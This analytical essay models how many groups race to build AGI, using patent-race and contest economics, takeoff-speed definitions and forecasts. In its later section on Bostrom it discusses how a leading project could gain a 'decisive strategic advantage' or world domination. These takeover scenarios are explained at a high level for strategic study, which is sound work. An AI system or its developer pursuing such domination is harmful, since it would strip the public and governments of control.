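# How the number of groups competing to build AGI depends on the pace of progress and on belief that AGI is near

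## What it means for groups to compete to build AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it. The number of groups still in serious contention when one of them succeeds plausibly depends on how abruptly the technology advances and how many people see AGI coming. A sudden breakthrough that few people expected would leave few groups in contention, because most possible rivals would never have started and the rest would have no time to respond. Slow, visible and widely expected progress would draw in many groups, because investors, founders and governments would have a reason to join and years to do so.

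This is a conditional forecast. It could hold whether AGI arrives in two years or in thirty, and it does not include an estimate of which kind of progress is likelier. The words "fast" and "belief" need some care, because people in this field use "fast" to mean several different things and "belief" to refer to the opinions of people who control very different resources.

AGI requires ability across many kinds of work. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by September 2026. A system with that score is not AGI if it cannot also plan a marketing campaign or audit a hospital's accounts. Forecasters often prefer milestones that are easier to define. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use a narrower one, the "superhuman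 AI researcher", which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also use a higher one, AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

A competing group is a company, laboratory or state project that is trying to build AGI independently of the others. OpenAI and Anthropic each count as one, but a firm that builds a legal assistant on another company's model does not, and neither does a second research team inside OpenAI. Mergers reduce the count. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers what would happen if the West centralised its AGI development, which would combine several groups into one even though none had stopped trying to build AGI.

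Entry is the decision to start, fund or join a new competing group. An early example is OpenCog, the open-source AGI project that Goertzel and Pitt (2012) describe as their own in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. Entering does not put a group in the leading tier, which consists of the groups whose best models are close enough to the strongest that any of them could plausibly reach AGI first. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, depicts a single fictional company, OpenBrain, far ahead of every other American developer. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that OpenAI was probably ahead when he and his co-authors began writing in early 2024, and that they projected that situation forward. He now thinks a close race is more likely, which would mean a leading tier of several groups.

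The lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. If one laboratory finishes a model in January and its closest rival matches that model in June, the lead is five months, even if the first laboratory has improved its models further by then. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) recounts a short takeoff in the OpenBrain scenario, from fully automated coding to superintelligence within 2027.

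### Three senses of pace

People who say that AI progress is fast may mean that capability is growing quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks this with a "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in human working time. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that two of them had lowered their estimates of its doubling time in coding from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5.

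A given lead in time produces a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every *d* months and the lead is *L* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a lead of four months and a doubling time of four months, the leader's models can handle tasks twice as long as the follower's. If the doubling time were one month, the same lead would let them handle tasks sixteen times as long. A follower could therefore drop out of the leading tier when progress speeds up, even if it stayed the same number of months behind.

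Or the speaker may mean that the last step to AGI will be sudden. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures the size of a jump by how many years of progress, at the past rate, it delivers at once. Computer chess made a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and the researchers had verified around five such jumps. Very rapid growth is not sudden by this measure if it stays on trend. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point but still dangerous to ski down. The post discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson that needs no jump, yet takes only about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them.

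The third sense is the number of years that remain. This number too can be very small without a sudden jump in progress. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. One of their methods, which only extended the recent rate of progress in a straight line, gave a date before the end of 2027.

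The standard vocabulary is confusing. AI Impacts compares two definitions of "slow takeoff". The philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano called it slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. A five-year takeoff could easily be slow by Christiano's definition and moderate by Bostrom's. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI at each stage is already helping to build the next.

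A commenter on that post shows that these senses can differ, using an example in which takeoff is smooth, short and distant. In the example, superintelligence takes 10^34 computing operations to train, and the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10^33. In the year 2000, both thresholds could have been decades away. But they differ only by a factor of about three, which a growing industry might cover in a year.

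Suddenness determines whether rivals get any warning, and a higher growth rate means they fall further behind while they react. The years remaining before AGI determine whether a new group can matter at all, since it has to hire people, raise money and obtain chips before it can train anything. A start-up founded eighteen months before AGI is probably too late, even if every step toward AGI is visible.

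### Whose belief counts

Belief that AGI is near can also mean several things, depending on who holds it.

Insiders, meaning the researchers and heads of the laboratories, control skilled labour and the direction of research. They can found a group before anyone else takes the idea seriously, but they cannot pay for it for long. *AI 2027* notes that by April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The wider profession was much more cautious. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. He reviews eighteen months of forecasts and finds that company leaders expected slightly too much progress, AI experts expected too little, and the public and "superforecasters" (people with the best record in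 predicting geopolitical events) expected the least.

Investors, who control the capital, do not strictly need to believe in AGI to fund a competing group, because revenue alone may persuade them. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

Governments can create, merge or shut down competing groups because they control law, public money and, in some countries, access to chips. A commenter on the post about "slow" takeoff proposes treating the moment when senior officials "wake up" to AGI as a milestone, and asking how long after it AI becomes capable of taking over. Governments could take unprecedented action in that interval, so its length matters for planning in a way that the smoothness of AI progress does not.

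The public controls votes and, more loosely, permission. American polls from the autumn of 2026 show a good deal of unease. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% hold that view. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) found that Americans want to slow development without stopping it. None of these findings measures belief that AGI is near, and a person can worry about AI without expecting anything dramatic. The closest measure is in *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), where 18% of adults said AI already heavily influences their daily routine and another 45% expected it to within five years. Expecting AI to heavily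 influence a daily routine is still far from expecting a machine that can do nearly everyone's job.

Belief that AGI is near can increase the number of groups, because convinced investors fund new ones, but a convinced and frightened public might elect people who reduce it. Goertzel's "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that makes human-level AI broadly evident to the public and policy makers, would convince investors and the public at more or less the same time, but they can also change their minds separately and at different speeds. Even specialists change their views abruptly. Less than three months before their November forecast, the most bullish forecaster among Lifland and his colleagues had given a superhuman AI researcher only even odds of arriving before 2029. He changed his mind mainly because of one METR report on how much AI was already accelerating research at Anthropic.

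### Four cases

People who write about takeoff usually link the number of competing groups only to the pace of progress. *What are the top priorities in a slow takeoff*, a question posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, says its author had for years assumed a fast takeoff "and therefore a unipolar world", in which a single project dominates. It associates slow takeoff with many competitors. Adding belief that AGI is near as a second factor gives four cases.

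| | Few people expect AGI soon | Many people expect AGI soon |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden progress | One group, or very few. Hardly anyone has entered, and nobody has time to follow. | Many at the start, perhaps one at the finish. Belief brings groups in early, and the jump leaves most of them behind. |
| Gradual progress | A few, with some late arrivals. Rivals have time to copy the leader but see little reason to pay for it. | Many, several of them in the leading tier. Rivals have the motive, the money and the time. |

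The reasoning behind the top-left case goes back at least to a comment by Christiano on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book. He wrote that if the importance of AI research rose slowly from a small part of the world economy to most of it, it would not matter much who started with what. If it rose fast, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. But he added that this works only if the change is unanticipated, which he thought not too likely. If others saw the change coming, they would bid for the same researchers and machines beforehand.

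Few people may expect AGI even when progress is gradual, because whether they notice the progress depends on what they watch. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. The AI part can grow steadily for years and barely move world output until just before it overtakes the rest, so an official who watches GDP would see nothing unusual until very late. Something like this was true in October 2026, when Todd could find no large effect of AI on GDP or employment. Investors, however, were watching company revenue and had already seen signs of progress there. The world of 2026 therefore belongs in one column of the table for people who watch GDP and in another for investors.

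If AGI arrives suddenly but is widely expected, the number of competing groups depends on when they are counted. Groups decide whether to enter based on what they expect, but whether they are still in contention at the end depends on how the jump in progress affects them. Many groups might be competing a year before AGI, and only one might matter a month after it, so any claim that "many" or "few" groups are competing in this case needs a date.

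There is some reason to think that a jump matters less when groups expect it. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers who knew this would spend heavily to reach that speed, up to nearly a hundred times the old cost. Bullet speed might still jump, but profits would not, because the cost of reaching the threshold would have used up most of the gain. By the same logic, many well-funded groups working towards a known threshold should reach it at fairly similar times. AI Impacts calls the argument theoretical and is unsure how well supported it is. The argument also seems weakest if the jump to AGI comes from an idea that one group has and the others cannot buy.

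One company could be the only finisher even without a jump in capabilities. Lifland points out in the AXRP interview that a government might pick a favourite among companies with similar capabilities. If officials used that company's AI all the time and did what its chief executive wanted, it could probably crush its competitors.

### Why the number matters

Forethought argues that when several projects are trying to build AGI, each has an incentive to move before the others, and that this incentive could be strong enough to make them neglect safety precautions. Merging the projects might help less than one would hope, because teams inside a single project can race too. Lifland expects a close contest to worsen the racing, since the companies do not trust each other. But he also thinks it would make one company or government a bit less likely to end up in control of everything, because more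 centres of power can check one another.

The number of groups also determines how many parties an agreement needs. Each additional group has to accept the terms, and the others have to monitor it. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* calls for an international organisation that could coordinate the leading efforts and slow frontier development when necessary, but concedes that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". Goertzel and Pitt doubted that a ban could last if even a few countries refused it, because those countries would gain an advantage over the ones that stopped, and AGI development is much harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test.

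## Why a group enters the race

A group that tries to build AGI has to pay for researchers and chips years before it knows whether it will win anything. Its founders and backers have to weigh that cost against what AGI would be worth to them, given the chance that they fail or somebody else builds it first. Economists studied this kind of decision around 1980, in models of companies racing for a patent, and recent models of AI competition build on that work.

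### Patent races and free entry

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, describes a race between identical firms. Each firm makes one payment at the start, and the size of that payment determines the firm's chance of making the discovery in any given year. The first firm to make the discovery takes the whole prize. Firms keep joining as long as a newcomer can expect to cover its costs. Economists call this free entry, even when entering is very expensive. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which models firms deciding how much work to automate, uses the same general rule. Its number of firms is the largest at which each still earns back its entry cost.

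Loury concluded that free entry can bring in more firms than is good for society. For example, suppose a discovery is worth $100 billion, both to the winner and to society, and the discount rate is 10% a year. Each laboratory costs $22 billion and has about a 10% chance of success per year. After discounting for the wait, a single laboratory can expect $50 billion before costs. Two laboratories would probably finish sooner, so together they can expect $67 billion, or $33 billion each. Three can expect $75 billion together, or $25 billion each. A fourth could expect only $20 billion, so it stays out. Three laboratories therefore enter, although the second and third each add less to the total than they cost.

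Three laboratories therefore enter, although the second adds only $17 billion to the total and the third only $8 billion, and each costs $22 billion. The second and third join because most of what they expect to win would otherwise go to the laboratories already in the race. Loury found that firms also spend too much once they are in the race, for much the same reason, since each firm ignores how its own effort reduces its rivals' chances.

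In Loury's model, each firm spends less as the number of rivals grows, although the first discovery still comes sooner. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, instead assumed that firms pay something at the start and then keep paying until one of them wins. Their assumption seems closer to the situation of an AI company, which pays for salaries and computing every month. Under it, each firm spends more as rivals join, but Loury's conclusion that too many firms enter still holds. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition can push research beyond the socially best level, and that it can make research too fast and firms too cautious in their choice of technical gambles.

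The argument for overcrowding weakens if the racers are trying different things. Nelson and colleagues, quoted on the intellectual property site IPdigIT (2014), say patent-race models presume that firms focus on a single research alternative. A new AGI group that tries an idea nobody else would have tried doesn't duplicate anyone's work. The number of firms also might not affect how much research gets done. In Sah and Stiglitz's *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, the number of projects and the effort spent on them are the same however many firms share the market, and the total is lower than would be best for society.

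My example also assumed that the winner's prize equals the benefit to society.

With AGI, the winner's gain could differ greatly from the value to society, in either direction. The winner could not charge for every benefit, and it would not bear all the damage if something went badly wrong. So although the patent literature gives a good reason to expect many groups to enter the race, it does not settle whether that would be harmful.

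### A simple contest

A standard contest model can turn the comparison of prize and cost into a number of groups. Suppose *n* equal groups compete for an expected prize *V*, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. Economists call this a Tullock contest, and it works like a raffle in which each group buys as many tickets as it likes. A group that spends *x* while its rivals spend *Y* in total can expect to net

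*V* · *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

A group keeps spending until one more dollar adds just a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *V* · *Y*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. The groups are equal, so *Y* is (*n* − 1)*x*, and solving for *x* gives spending of (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*² per group. The general formula in *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026), which allows contestants to value the prize differently, gives the same answer when the values are equal. Each group wins *V*/*n* on average, which leaves it *V*/*n*² after subtracting its spending.

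If a group must also pay a fixed cost *F* before it can compete, entry is worthwhile as long as *V*/*n*² is at least *F*, so the number of groups is about √(*V*/*F*), rounded down.

The expected prize depends on belief and on time:

*V* = *p* · *W* · e^(−*rT*)

Here *W* is the value of winning, *r* is the yearly discount rate and *T* is the expected number of years to AGI. Belief in success, *p*, is the probability that the race produces the prize at all. It does not include a group's chance of beating its rivals, which the contest model already accounts for.

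The table uses a prize of $10 trillion and a discount rate of 10%. These inputs are invented, so the results are an illustration, not an estimate of how many groups there will be.

| Belief in success | Years to AGI | Entry cost | Expected prize today | Groups that enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | $20 billion | $14 billion | 0 |
| 30% | 5 | $20 billion | $1.8 trillion | 9 |
| 50% | 3 | $20 billion | $3.7 trillion | 13 |
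| 50% | 3 | $100 billion | $3.7 trillion | 6 |

In the first row, the expected prize is smaller than the entry cost, so AGI is not worth pursuing even for a group with no rivals. In the second row, nine groups would each net about $22 billion before the entry cost. A tenth group would reduce that to $18 billion each, which is too little to cover the entry cost.

Most of the difference between those two rows comes from belief. Four groups would enter if belief were 30% and AGI were still twenty years away, but only one would if AGI were five years away and belief stayed at 1%. The discount rate matters too, and investors in risky companies may well demand more than 10%. At a discount rate of 30%, the number of groups falls from nine to five in the second row and from thirteen to ten in the third.

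The number of groups grows with the square root of the expected prize, so each additional group is harder to attract than the last. Doubling the expected prize raises the number of groups by only about 40%. If AGI is five years away and entry costs $20 billion, the first group will enter if it believes the chance of success is 0.3%, while the ninth must believe it is 27%. A few committed backers could therefore start a race, but a crowded race requires strong and widely shared belief.

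The nine groups in the second row waste almost the whole prize competing for it. They spend about $1.8 trillion between them, including entry costs, and can expect to keep only $22 billion, while a single group could have kept nearly all of the prize. This contest overstates the waste because the date of AGI is fixed in it, whereas in Loury's model more racers bring the discovery forward. If entry makes AGI arrive sooner, it also raises the present value of the prize, which could draw in still more groups.

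The entry cost may also depend on the prize. If rivals respond to a larger prize by spending more, a newcomer has to spend more to be a serious competitor. *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?* notes that market structure and innovation determine each other, and cites John Sutton's 1998 result that an industry can have a minimum level of concentration even with free entry. If the entry cost in the contest above were always 1% of the expected prize, ten groups would enter no matter how large the prize became, so stronger belief that AGI is near would raise the cost of entry but not the number of groups.

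### Naudé and Dimitri's contest

Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the decision to enter an AGI race in particular. They use an all-pay contest, in which the losers have to pay for their efforts too. There is one prize, for the team that builds a dominant AGI. If a team invests *x* and its rival invests *y*, the team's chance of winning is

*a* · *x*/(*b* + *x* + *y*).

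The team's technology and knowledge set *a*, the ceiling on its chance of success. The number *b* measures how hard the research is. Because of *b*, a team can fail even without a rival, and it is possible that nobody builds AGI.

The important assumption is that each team tries to make its chance of winning as high as possible, provided that it does not expect to lose money. A team therefore keeps investing until its expected profit is zero. If each unit of research costs *c* and the prize is worth 1, this happens when the two teams' combined investment reaches *a*/*c* − *b*, which Naudé and Dimitri call the team's competition coefficient.

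Suppose the prize is worth $100 billion, both teams have a ceiling of 50%, and *b* is 10 units of research. The first team pays $1 billion per unit and breaks even when total research reaches 40 units. The second pays $1.25 billion per unit and breaks even at 30. The first team buys 40 units, has a 40% chance of winning and expects to earn back what it spent. The second team stays out because its first unit would cost $1.25 billion and add slightly less than $1 billion to its expected winnings. It would stay out even if its costs were only 1% higher than the first team's.

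The same reasoning applies with any number of teams. Only the team with the highest coefficient takes part, or several teams if they tie for the highest. Naudé and Dimitri concluded that the number of competing teams is "unlikely ever to be very large" because AGI is so difficult to build. They thought this was good news, since they expected AGI to be harder to control with more teams competing.

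They estimated from their reading of the industry that there were around half a dozen serious contenders in 2018, whereas their model would normally leave one contender. They supported the estimate by noting that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning, but acknowledged that the patent data left out Chinese firms such as Tencent and Alibaba. Patents turned out to be a poor guide to who would compete, since OpenAI was not among the three dominant applicants and Anthropic did not exist yet.

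The result also depends on the leading team being willing to spend all its expected profit to improve its chance of winning. Naudé and Dimitri show that if the stronger team maximises profit instead, it invests less, and the weaker team may then enter. (They state the reverse when previewing the model, but the proof is clear.) In the example, the stronger team would cut its research from 40 units to 8, and the weaker team would enter with 22. The weaker team would then have a 27.5% chance of winning, against 10% for the stronger team, because it is willing to break even. An AGI company that cares more about winning than about profit could therefore keep out rivals that a profit-maximising company would not.

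### Intermediate prizes, taxes and public procurement

Naudé and Dimitri then add an intermediate prize for an AI that is advanced and valuable but not dominant. More than one team can win it. Teams invest more because their research can pay off even if they don't build AGI. If the first team in the example also had a chance, again capped at 50%, of winning a $20 billion intermediate prize, it would buy 50 units of research instead of 40, and its chance of building AGI would rise from 40% to about 42%.

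The effect of such a prize on the number of teams is less clear. Naudé and Dimitri suggest in one place that it would attract more competitors, and in another that it might reduce the number who can afford to compete. In their equations it usually does neither, because the team with the highest coefficient still keeps the others out. But if the research is so difficult that nobody would otherwise attempt it, an intermediate prize could lead the first team to start.

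Naudé and Dimitri nevertheless recommend that governments offer intermediate prizes through public procurement. A government would commission advanced AI, require developers to build certain constraints into it, and coordinate the search for AGI so that fewer teams compete wastefully. They accept that this would amount to nationalising AGI, but see that partly as an advantage, since it could keep private monopolies from taking all the gains.

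Their tax proposal works in the opposite direction, by making the main prize smaller. A government would announce in advance that it will tax the winner according to how unfriendly its AGI is, at a rate ranging from near zero for a friendly one up to 100% for the worst. In their model, a high enough tax keeps everyone out. The threshold for the first team in the example is 80%. A tax has a milder effect in the raffle contest, where a 50% rate would cut the thirteen groups in the table's third row to nine.

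Both proposals depend on governments being able to judge whether an AGI is friendly. The government would collect the tax only after a team has won, when a company with a dominant AGI might be able to refuse to pay. If teams expect that, announcing the tax will not deter them. Naudé and Dimitri also admit that the tax would need global coordination, although they thought this less pressing while only a handful of countries did advanced AI research.

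### Unequal groups

The two contests differ in whether a weaker group competes. In Naudé and Dimitri's version, a tiny disadvantage is enough to keep it out. In the raffle contest, where every group maximises profit, at least two always compete if there is no entry cost. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026) shows that when there are three groups, the weakest stays out only if the ratio of its cost to the value it places on the prize is greater than the other two groups' ratios added together. If the two leading groups are equally efficient, a third can have almost twice the costs of either and still find it worth competing.

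If there is also a cost to enter, a group's other costs must be closer to the leaders' for entry to be worthwhile. With the expected prize of $1.8 trillion from the table's second row, a third group with costs 50% above the two leaders' would win about 14% of the time and net around $37 billion before the entry cost, so it would enter if entry cost $20 billion. If its costs were 75% above the leaders', it would net only $8 billion, so it would stay out.

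A rival's head start can deter a group from entering more than high costs do. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), point out that no firm can pull ahead in Loury's model, because past research does not improve a firm's present chance of discovery. In their own model it does, and they assume that the race would be profitable for one firm but not for two that both stay to the end. If the follower cannot overtake, even the smallest head start makes it drop out. Both firms can see that the leader will be first to reach the point where continuing is profitable, so the follower has no reason to begin.

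A group that is behind stays in the race if it has some chance of taking the lead. It can have that chance when research has several stages and it might complete one first, or when the leader learns about its rival's progress only after a delay. Fudenberg and colleagues found that firms in such races compete hard while they are nearly level, and that once one firm gets far enough ahead, the others drop out.

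AI research has distinct stages and a good deal of secrecy, so a late entrant probably has some chance of winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a contest in which arriving earlier improves a laboratory's odds but doesn't guarantee the prize. A laboratory one year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with one third if all three are level. Each follower still has about a 22% chance, which could easily justify staying in a race for trillions of dollars. These figures come from an illustrative calibration, so they are weak evidence of how much a real year's lead is worth.

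Established companies can also discourage entry through their prices. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a second developer that sees the first one's licence fee before deciding whether to pay a fixed cost to enter. It enters only if it would win the customer and earn more than the entry cost. The first developer can therefore keep it out by charging a low fee, and if entry is expensive enough, it can charge a high fee and still have no competitor.

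### Revenue before AGI

A company can earn money from AI long before anyone builds AGI, even if it does not win the race. These earnings are the closest thing in practice to Naudé and Dimitri's intermediate prize. Suppose each group can expect to earn profits along the way with a present value of $10 billion. Those profits would cover half of a $20 billion entry cost whether or not the group wins, and the number of groups in the table's second row would rise from nine to thirteen. Even in the first row, where belief is only 1% and AGI is twenty years away, one group would now enter.

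If profits earned before AGI covered the whole cost of entry, groups would enter even without believing in AGI, and the formula would set no limit on their number. In practice, the market would limit it, because companies that sell similar models have to share customers and compete on price. But revenue weakens the link between belief and entry. A company that began by selling useful software could become a serious contender to build AGI because the same models led there.

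### Fear of a rival's values

Some founders may care less about winning the prize than about who else might win it. Naudé and Dimitri mention a motive beyond money, an almost religious belief in technology as humanity's saviour, and fear of a rival's values could be just as strong. If a founder thinks a rival's victory would be a disaster, staying out of the race has a negative expected value instead of a value of zero. The founder's incentive to enter then depends on the difference in value between winning and the rival winning, which is larger than the prize alone.

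This can make the effective prize much larger. If every group in the table's second row dreaded a rival's victory as much as it valued its own, the effective prize would double and thirteen groups would enter instead of nine. Each group's expected financial loss would then be about $138 billion. Investors seeking a return would not fund this if they understood it, so founders with this motive need backers who share their fear or overestimate their odds of winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also describes firms that race despite a negative expected value.

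Public statements are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Somebody asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world. A founder who feared a rival's values might well say this, but so might one who wanted only profit and thought a catastrophe would ruin everyone.

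Fear also changes how a group responds to new competitors. In an ordinary contest, each new entrant makes the race less attractive to everyone else. But a new entrant that others distrust could lead them to enter too. Conversely, a founder who trusts an existing group might work there instead of starting another.

### Investors who copy one another

The entry formula assumes that everyone forms a belief independently and knows how many others will enter. But investors often have to judge a technology they do not understand well, and one obvious clue is what other investors are doing. If belief starts at 10%, with AGI five years away and an entry cost of $20 billion, five groups enter. If other investors take this as evidence and raise their belief to 30%, the number grows to nine. If that persuades them to raise it to 50%, the number grows to twelve, even though nobody has learned anything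 new about AGI.

Investors can also fund too many groups if they act at the same time. If twenty groups raised money at once in a race that could support nine, each would net less than $5 billion before subtracting the $20 billion cost of entry. They would all have done better to stay out, but none could have known this without knowing the others' plans.

Groups cannot recover the entry cost once they have paid it. If belief that AGI is near later falls, they still have reason to continue as long as their expected winnings exceed their remaining costs and they can borrow the money. The number of competing groups could therefore stay for some time above the number that current belief would attract.

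## Sudden and gradual progress

The pace of progress after groups enter the race affects how many are still in contention at the end. By the formula 2^(*L*/*d*) from earlier, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Suppose that the leader has four rivals, which are 2, 4, 8 and 12 months behind, and that a group stays in the leading tier as long as the leader is at most twice as capable. The leading tier then includes all five groups if capability doubles every year, three if it doubles every six months, two if it doubles every three months, and only the leader if it doubles every month.

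The cut-off of two is arbitrary. To be *R* times as capable as a follower, a leader needs a lead of *d* · log₂*R*, where *d* is the doubling time. People disagree about how large *R* must be before the followers stop mattering. In a guest contribution to Grace's reading group on Bostrom's book, Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That is about 13 doublings, which would require a lead of 13 years if the doubling time is a year, or 13 months if it is a month.

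AI companies have grown a great deal since Christiano wrote this in 2014. A company that spends $50 billion a year would reach the same scale by growing 200-fold, which is fewer than eight doublings. One participant in the reading group thought Christiano's requirement was too strong, because a project that could overpower the world's main armies would not need to match the world's output. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war. He thought governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to seize theirs.

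### The window for new entrants

Suppose belief that AGI is near spreads *G* years before AGI arrives, and a new group needs *B* years to become competitive. Groups founded in the last *B* years are too late, so only *G* − *B* years of entrants count. If there are *n* incumbents and *e* new groups a year, the number in contention at the end is

*n* + *e* · (*G* − *B*),

or just *n* if *G* is smaller than *B*.

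If there are three incumbents, four groups enter each year, and each entrant needs two years to become competitive, a one-year gap leaves three competitive groups and a five-year gap gives fifteen. These numbers are invented to illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast.

The formula also assumes that nobody quits, merges or runs out of money. In the raffle contest described earlier, a race with AGI five years away and a 30% belief in success could support nine groups. Here the ninth group would arrive in time if the gap were three and a half years. Money would limit the number of groups if the gap were longer, and time would limit it if the gap were shorter.

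The gap starts when people come to believe that AGI is near, which may be long after the first visible sign of progress. Two worlds with identical technology could therefore end up with different numbers of groups because investors in one noticed sooner. The time a newcomer needs to become competitive can also vary. Faster progress may lengthen it, because the newcomer has to match the level the leaders will have reached by then, while published methods and rented computing power shorten it. If catching up took four years instead of two, the five-year gap would give seven groups instead of fifteen.

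### Bostrom's argument

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks whether one project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. He uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority large enough to allow complete world domination. He compares the length of the takeoff with the typical gap between competing projects.

To estimate the usual gap between the leader and the runner-up, he looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The second country was about 49 months behind on the fission bomb, 36 on the fusion bomb, 4 on satellites, 1 on human spaceflight, 4 on the intercontinental missile and 60 on missiles that carry several independently targeted warheads. Today's leading AI developers also seem to be months apart.

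A takeoff that is fast by Bostrom's definition is shorter than any of these lags, so the first project would almost certainly finish its takeoff before the second one started. A slow takeoff is longer than all of them, so several projects would probably go through it at the same time. A moderate takeoff could lead to either outcome.

Even when two projects' takeoffs overlap, the gap between them may widen, because progress speeds up once an AI does most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom gives an example in which a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to this point, which he calls the "crossover", and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival reached the crossover. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, even though its takeoff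 lasted a year.

A simple model in the preceding chapter of the book makes it possible to calculate how the gap grows. While people do most of the research, capability doubles every eighteen months. After the crossover, it grows according to

d*I*/d*t* = *k*(1 + *I*)*I*,

where *I* is capability as a multiple of its level at the crossover and *k* is ln 2/18 per month. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and capability has grown a thousandfold shortly before month 18, when the equation goes to infinity.

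If two projects follow this curve six months apart, the leader is 1.26 times as capable as the follower when it reaches the crossover, and 2.3 times as capable a year later. By the time the leader's capability has grown a thousandfold, it is about 260 times as capable as the follower, which is still six months behind.

Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration. It assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier, and he expects this to stop when the system approaches physical limits, if not sooner. If research stayed equally hard, growth would settle into an ordinary exponential, and the leader's relative advantage would stop increasing.

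Competitors can also narrow the leader's advantage by copying its discoveries. But Bostrom points out that a follower can fall too far behind to use them. A leader might also prevent leaks or sabotage its rivals. If an AI did the research, there would be no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire.

He doubts that lags can shrink to almost nothing unless projects coordinate. If two projects try different approaches and one works better, the other may need many months to switch, even if it can watch its rival closely. A participant in Grace's reading group objected that a project with access to its rival's code could simply run it. Another participant answered that the code might depend on particular hardware, and that a project may take a while to accept that its own approach is worse.

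Bostrom was unsure how large the winning project would be. If AGI requires one last insight and the rest is in the open literature, a small team or even a lone hacker could build it. If it requires tuning many parts to work together, the project will probably be large. He also considered that the first human-level AI might run on expensive supercomputers. Its owner could not cheaply give it a thousand times more computing power, which would make a slow takeoff more plausible. The computing budgets of 2026 are much closer to this last scenario than to the lone hacker scenario.

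The people who build a system may not control it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak to build the first atomic bombs, but the American military and government decided what to do with the bombs. A few competing groups can therefore include a very large number of researchers who have no say in how AGI is used.

### How often technology jumps

Bostrom admits that a transition as quick and large as a fast takeoff has no precedent outside myth and religion. Smaller jumps have happened. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on a search for them in 37 technological trends. The researchers extended each trend forward as a straight line or an exponential curve and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly delivered more than a century of progress, and another five clearly delivered between ten and a hundred years.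 Another 48 departed from their trends by at least ten years, but those trends were too unclear for this to be remarkable.

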